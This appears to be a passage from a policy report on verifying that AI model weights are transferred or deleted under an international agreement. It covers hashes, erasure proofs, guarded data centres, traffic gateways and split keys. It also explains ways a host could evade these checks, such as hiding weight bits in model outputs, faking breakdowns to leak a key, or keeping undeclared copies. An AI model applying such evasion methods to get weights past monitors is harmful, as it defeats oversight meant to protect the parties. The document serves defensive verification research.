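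A matching hash proves only that the receiver got the model the sender registered. If the sender registered an old or deliberately weakened model, the hashes will still match. Hashes are also a poor way to find leftover copies, because someone could slightly alter one of the trillion parameters, which would change the hash without changing how the model behaves.

Observers can check whether the delivered file is the model in use by comparing its answers with those from the sender's public service. They could send a few hundred questions to the service from ordinary accounts, then put the same questions to the delivered model. Models usually generate text partly at random, so an exact comparison also requires the sender's settings and random seeds. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) reports that many systems already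 reproduce their outputs bit for bit when the chips, software and batch size are the same.

This comparison would not reveal a stronger model that the sender keeps for its army. Scher and Thiergart describe a stricter check, in which the model runs in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a chip that can report what software it is running. Observers could then confirm that the same code and weights were used in the test and in everyday operation. But Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

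Training records could show where a model came from. In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a way to keep them:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the model's design, its training data and its starting weights.
2. During training, the developer's computers publish hashes of intermediate results, while a separate device hashes the traffic between machines.
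3. An auditor picks training steps at random.
4. For each step, the developer supplies a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that it carried out the registered calculation without revealing the data or the weights.

These records could link a delivered file to a specific large training run, so the sender could not pass off a small, cheap model as the product of that run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a working proof of concept is about 36 months away and would add roughly 2 to 10% to the cost of training. Existing zero-knowledge systems can handle models of up to about 13 billion parameters. The first version would also exclude "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each word and include several of the largest current models. It could not cover models that have already been trained.

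The method would make the model harder to delete later, because the developer would store the weights from every recent training step so that an auditor could challenge any of those steps. For a model of 405 billion parameters, the weights from 100 steps would fill 81 terabytes. Near the end of training, these would be 100 almost identical copies of the model.

### Emptying a machine

An observer who wanted to be sure that a warehouse held no contraband could fill it to the roof with numbered sandbags and then ask to see some of them. A *proof of erasure* does much the same to a computer. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, describe versions that work as follows:

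1. The observer sends the device enough random data to fill its memory, or a short random seed from which the device must calculate that much data.
2. The device stores the data, which overwrites whatever was there.
3. The observer asks for randomly chosen blocks and times each reply.
4. The device passes if every reply is correct and on time.

The time limit stops a dishonest device from keeping its old contents and, when asked for the missing blocks, recalculating them or fetching them from a distant accomplice. Earlier software methods needed observers to cut the device off from all communication, which is hard to guarantee. Bursuc and colleagues proved that it is enough for the accomplice to be too far away to answer in time.

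Suppose a server has 15 terabytes of storage and its owner secretly keeps a one-terabyte model on it. The server has no room for one-fifteenth of the random data, so each request has a 6.7% chance of exposing the gap. The chance that at least one of 100 requests exposes it is 1 − (14/15)^100, or about 99.9%.

*Memory Wipes* (samdorey, 2026) reports early trials by the engineering company Amodo Design. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, the program overwrote more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of memory and all of an attached drive. The team then tested the method on a server with NVIDIA H200 chips. The server's main processor could calculate about 40,900 hashes in the millisecond allowed for a reply, so the team arranged the data to make rebuilding one missing block take at least 65,536 hashes.

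From these tests, samdorey estimated that wiping the working memory of one compute tray in NVIDIA's newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes. Disks are much slower. A one-terabyte drive took about an hour and 35 minutes to fill, and the 15 terabytes of disk storage in a GB200 tray could take more than a day. Up to a gigabyte would probably go unwiped, because the wiping program has to be stored somewhere. That is only a thousandth of a one-terabyte model, but more than enough to hold an encryption key.

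The host must also wipe all its connected machines at the same time, including network switches, which have their own memory. Otherwise it could move the model from one machine to the next, ahead of the observers. The observers must also know how much memory each device really has, because a drive could pass the check while an undeclared chip inside it still held a copy.

The test covers only the devices in front of the observers, however well it works. The mathematical proof by Bursuc and colleagues assumes an outside accomplice with unlimited memory. The accomplice cannot help the device pass, but it can keep the model. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes a related limit in removing training data from language models, noting that deleting records from one store does not show that they are gone from backups, caches, checkpoints or other copies.

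Even an honest developer could have trouble accounting for every copy. A company that serves a popular model may have loaded it onto thousands of machines, backed it up and sent copies to cloud providers, and it could easily forget one. If it deleted copies before the observers arrived, it would struggle to prove that it had, as Iraq did after destroying weapons without witnesses in 1991. The best evidence about a hidden copy would probably come from someone who knew about it.

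### Keeping the weights in one place

Observers have a better chance of confirming that no copies remain if they start before the model is trained. Harack and colleagues suggest that strict control over a model's creation could ensure that nobody can copy it. The parties could train the model inside a guarded data centre and never let the complete weights leave. Guarding an existing model's weights can only prevent later leaks, though it may still keep the weights from thieves and other governments.

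The building needs walls, guards, cameras and searches at the door, because a one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a 2025 talk, proposes combining these measures with chips that can report what they are running. Outsiders could check the cameras and door controls for tampering. The talk calls the existing technologies a "patchwork" that nobody has yet extended to a whole data centre.

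Computers can also leak information through radio signals, power cables or heat. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* proposes combining enclosures, sensors, jamming and unannounced hardware inspections. The estimated cost of the parts is less than 1% of the cost of the computers they would protect.

A data centre that does useful work still has to send out answers, so one safeguard is to limit how much data it can send. If a facility may send out only 10 gigabytes a day, stealing a one-terabyte model through its network would take at least 100 days. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends such limits and a rule that messages go out only in reply to outside requests. According to the paper, the AI company Anthropic already limits outgoing data to protect its weights.

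A busy service may need to send far more than 10 gigabytes a day, so observers would also need to check what is in the traffic. Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway for this purpose:

1. Every cable between the data centre and the outside world passes through the gateway.
2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each data packet where someone could hide a message. It uses random numbers that both sides help to generate, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries no information.
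3. It calculates hashes of the contents and sends only the hashes to the observers, while the host keeps the data.
4. The observers later choose some of the hashes. The host must send the matching data to a secure facility, where computers run the model again to see whether it really produces those answers.

In this design, each side uses some of its own processors, and simple glass splitters copy the light in the cables so that the other side can check what those processors send. The two sides therefore don't need a chip they both trust, which would require proving that a complex chip has no hidden flaw. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* applies the same approach to a whole data centre.

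In April 2026, Cankaya and colleagues expected that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, but they had not yet tested the design in hardware. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that monitoring a data centre's external links would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price, and that monitoring its much faster internal links would cost about 0.2 to 1.5%. Monitoring the internal links could show when a machine loads or saves weights, but copper links would be difficult to tap.

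### The leak in the answers

The largest remaining leak is in the model's answers. Chips can round numbers slightly differently when they repeat a calculation, so a checker has to accept small differences. A host could use that tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each *token* (a word or part of a word).

That adds up quickly in a large data centre. Cankaya and colleagues consider 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, for a total of 400 million. The hidden channel would then carry 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in about 2.3 days. This worst case assumes that every chip is fully occupied and the host controls every answer. With 1,000 chips, the same theft would take about 15 months, which is a good reason to keep a jointly guarded facility small.

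Exactly repeatable calculations would close most of this channel. The Chinese company DeepSeek published software for this in 2026, apparently with little loss of speed. Better statistical tests can also help. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a test that observers can repeat after every response while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm below a fixed limit. This limit matters because a false alarm could lead one government to accuse another of theft. The test quickly detected cruder attacks on four models, but 250 responses were not enough for it to detect some attacks that hid only a few hundredths of a bit in each token. Such a slow leak might not be much use for stealing a whole model, but it could carry a small secret, such as an encryption key.

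### Splitting the key

Encryption scrambles the weights so that only someone with the key can read them. Two governments can split the key so that neither can use it alone. For example, suppose the key is 1011, though real keys are often 256 bits long. One government holds a random number, 0110. The other holds 1101, which has a 1 in each place where the key and the random number differ. They can recover the key by combining the two numbers, but either number alone reveals nothing about it.

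Splitting the key also comes closest to making deletion verifiable. If the weights have never existed in readable form outside the guarded data centre, either government can make every encrypted copy useless by destroying its own share of the key. It doesn't have to find the copies or trust the other side to delete them. But this fails if anyone kept a readable copy from before the encryption, or recorded the complete key while it was in use.

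The mathematics is decades old and reliable, but the chips are a weakness because they have to unlock the weights to run the model. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes NVIDIA's "confidential computing", which protects data while a chip is using it, as insufficient against highly resourced adversaries. Harack and colleagues warn that a competent state with unrestricted physical access could undermine any control built into the hardware. Guards and cameras would therefore have to protect the chips as well.

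A key is also much easier to smuggle out than a model. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a host could send a little over 1,000 bits a day from their example data centre by faking breakdowns at chosen times. At that rate, sending a one-terabyte model would take more than 17 million years, but sending a 256-bit key would take about five hours. A host that had kept an encrypted copy of the model elsewhere would need to smuggle out only the key.

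### Checking how the receiver uses the model

The gateway's records would also help observers check what the model is doing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding secure processors that produce a receipt for each job the AI chips run. The receipts could show that the host ran an approved model with the agreed safeguards, and could also reveal unaccounted chip time. A facility with 1,000 chips has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month, so if the receipts cover only 700,000, the host has to explain the other 20,000. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips.

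Even perfect receipts would not show why someone sent a request. Harack and colleagues give the example of cybersecurity, where a defender looking for weaknesses in a network may send a model the same request as an attacker. Observers could confirm that the right model ran with its filters on, but they might be unable to tell which of the two sent the request.

### A transfer by the host's own engineers

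Suppose a government agrees to move its best model, which fills one terabyte, into a data centre that it will guard jointly with a rival. Its own engineers will carry out the transfer while the rival's observers watch. A careful plan might look like this:

1. A month ahead, the government registers the model's hash and lists every machine, backup and company that has a copy. The observers question the running model and save its answers.
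2. On the day, a jointly approved device calculates the hash of the file on a declared server. The engineers encrypt the file with a split key and copy it to drives, which both sides seal.
3. The observers travel with the drives to the joint data centre, where the gateway is already recording all traffic.
4. The two governments combine their shares of the key. They check the hash again and put the saved questions to the model.
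5. Once the model works, the engineers overwrite all the declared machines at the same time, and the observers ask for random blocks of the new data.

If an engineer, acting on orders, copied the model to an undeclared drive before the month began, the observers' findings would be the same as if the copy didn't exist. The hash would still match, the seals would be intact, the delivered model would give the right answers, and every declared machine would pass the erasure test.

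| What the observers could certify | What they could not certify |
|---|---|
| The delivered file matched the registered hash and gave the same answers as the model they had questioned | The government had no better model |
| Every declared machine was full of new data when they tested it | The government had declared every machine |
| Nobody had sent the whole model through the monitored links at a rate they could detect | Nobody had copied it earlier, carried it past the guards or leaked the key |
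| With working receipts, the data centre had run only approved jobs | Users had asked for help only with permitted purposes |

The data centre's location also matters because, as Harack and colleagues point out, a party leaving an agreement might seize whatever is on its territory. If both governments had put models into the shared facility, the one whose soldiers controlled the road to it could take the other's models. A neutral country would be safer, and the parties could also use hardware that stops working if someone moves it.

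### Are leftover copies useless without chips?

A chip register would be a good safeguard against mass use of a hidden copy, because weights do nothing without chips. If the register covered all the large clusters, a government with a hidden copy would have nowhere to run it on a large scale. It could not secretly provide the model to its whole economy from a few servers, and it would struggle to use the copy for research that needs thousands of chips. The monitoring in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is designed for that scale, meaning thousands of chips used for several months.

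But running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold the weights of a one-terabyte model. The draft treaty leaves up to 16 unregistered, which is enough to hold those weights and some working data. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at eight bits each, fits on a single H100.

Training a model takes far more computation than running it. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, according to figures that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite. Sixteen H100s, each performing 10^15 useful operations per second, would need about 75 years to repeat that training, but they could load the finished model and start using it the same day. A leftover copy therefore lets its owner skip training, the stage that chip controls are best at preventing.

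At the rate in Cankaya and colleagues' example, sixteen chips could also produce 32,000 tokens a second, enough for 320 automated agents writing 100 tokens a second each. The number of agents would probably be lower for a very large model on older chips, but even a few dozen could be dangerous if the model were good at breaking into computer systems or designing weapons.

A hidden copy might become less useful over time, because its owner could not improve it much without a large computing cluster and other countries could strengthen their defences. This would reduce the threat of cyberattacks more than the threat of weapons, since a working weapon design goes out of date more slowly. Negotiators who want a promise they can check could ask the sender not to run the model on more than a certain number of chips. They should still plan as if the sender has kept a copy.
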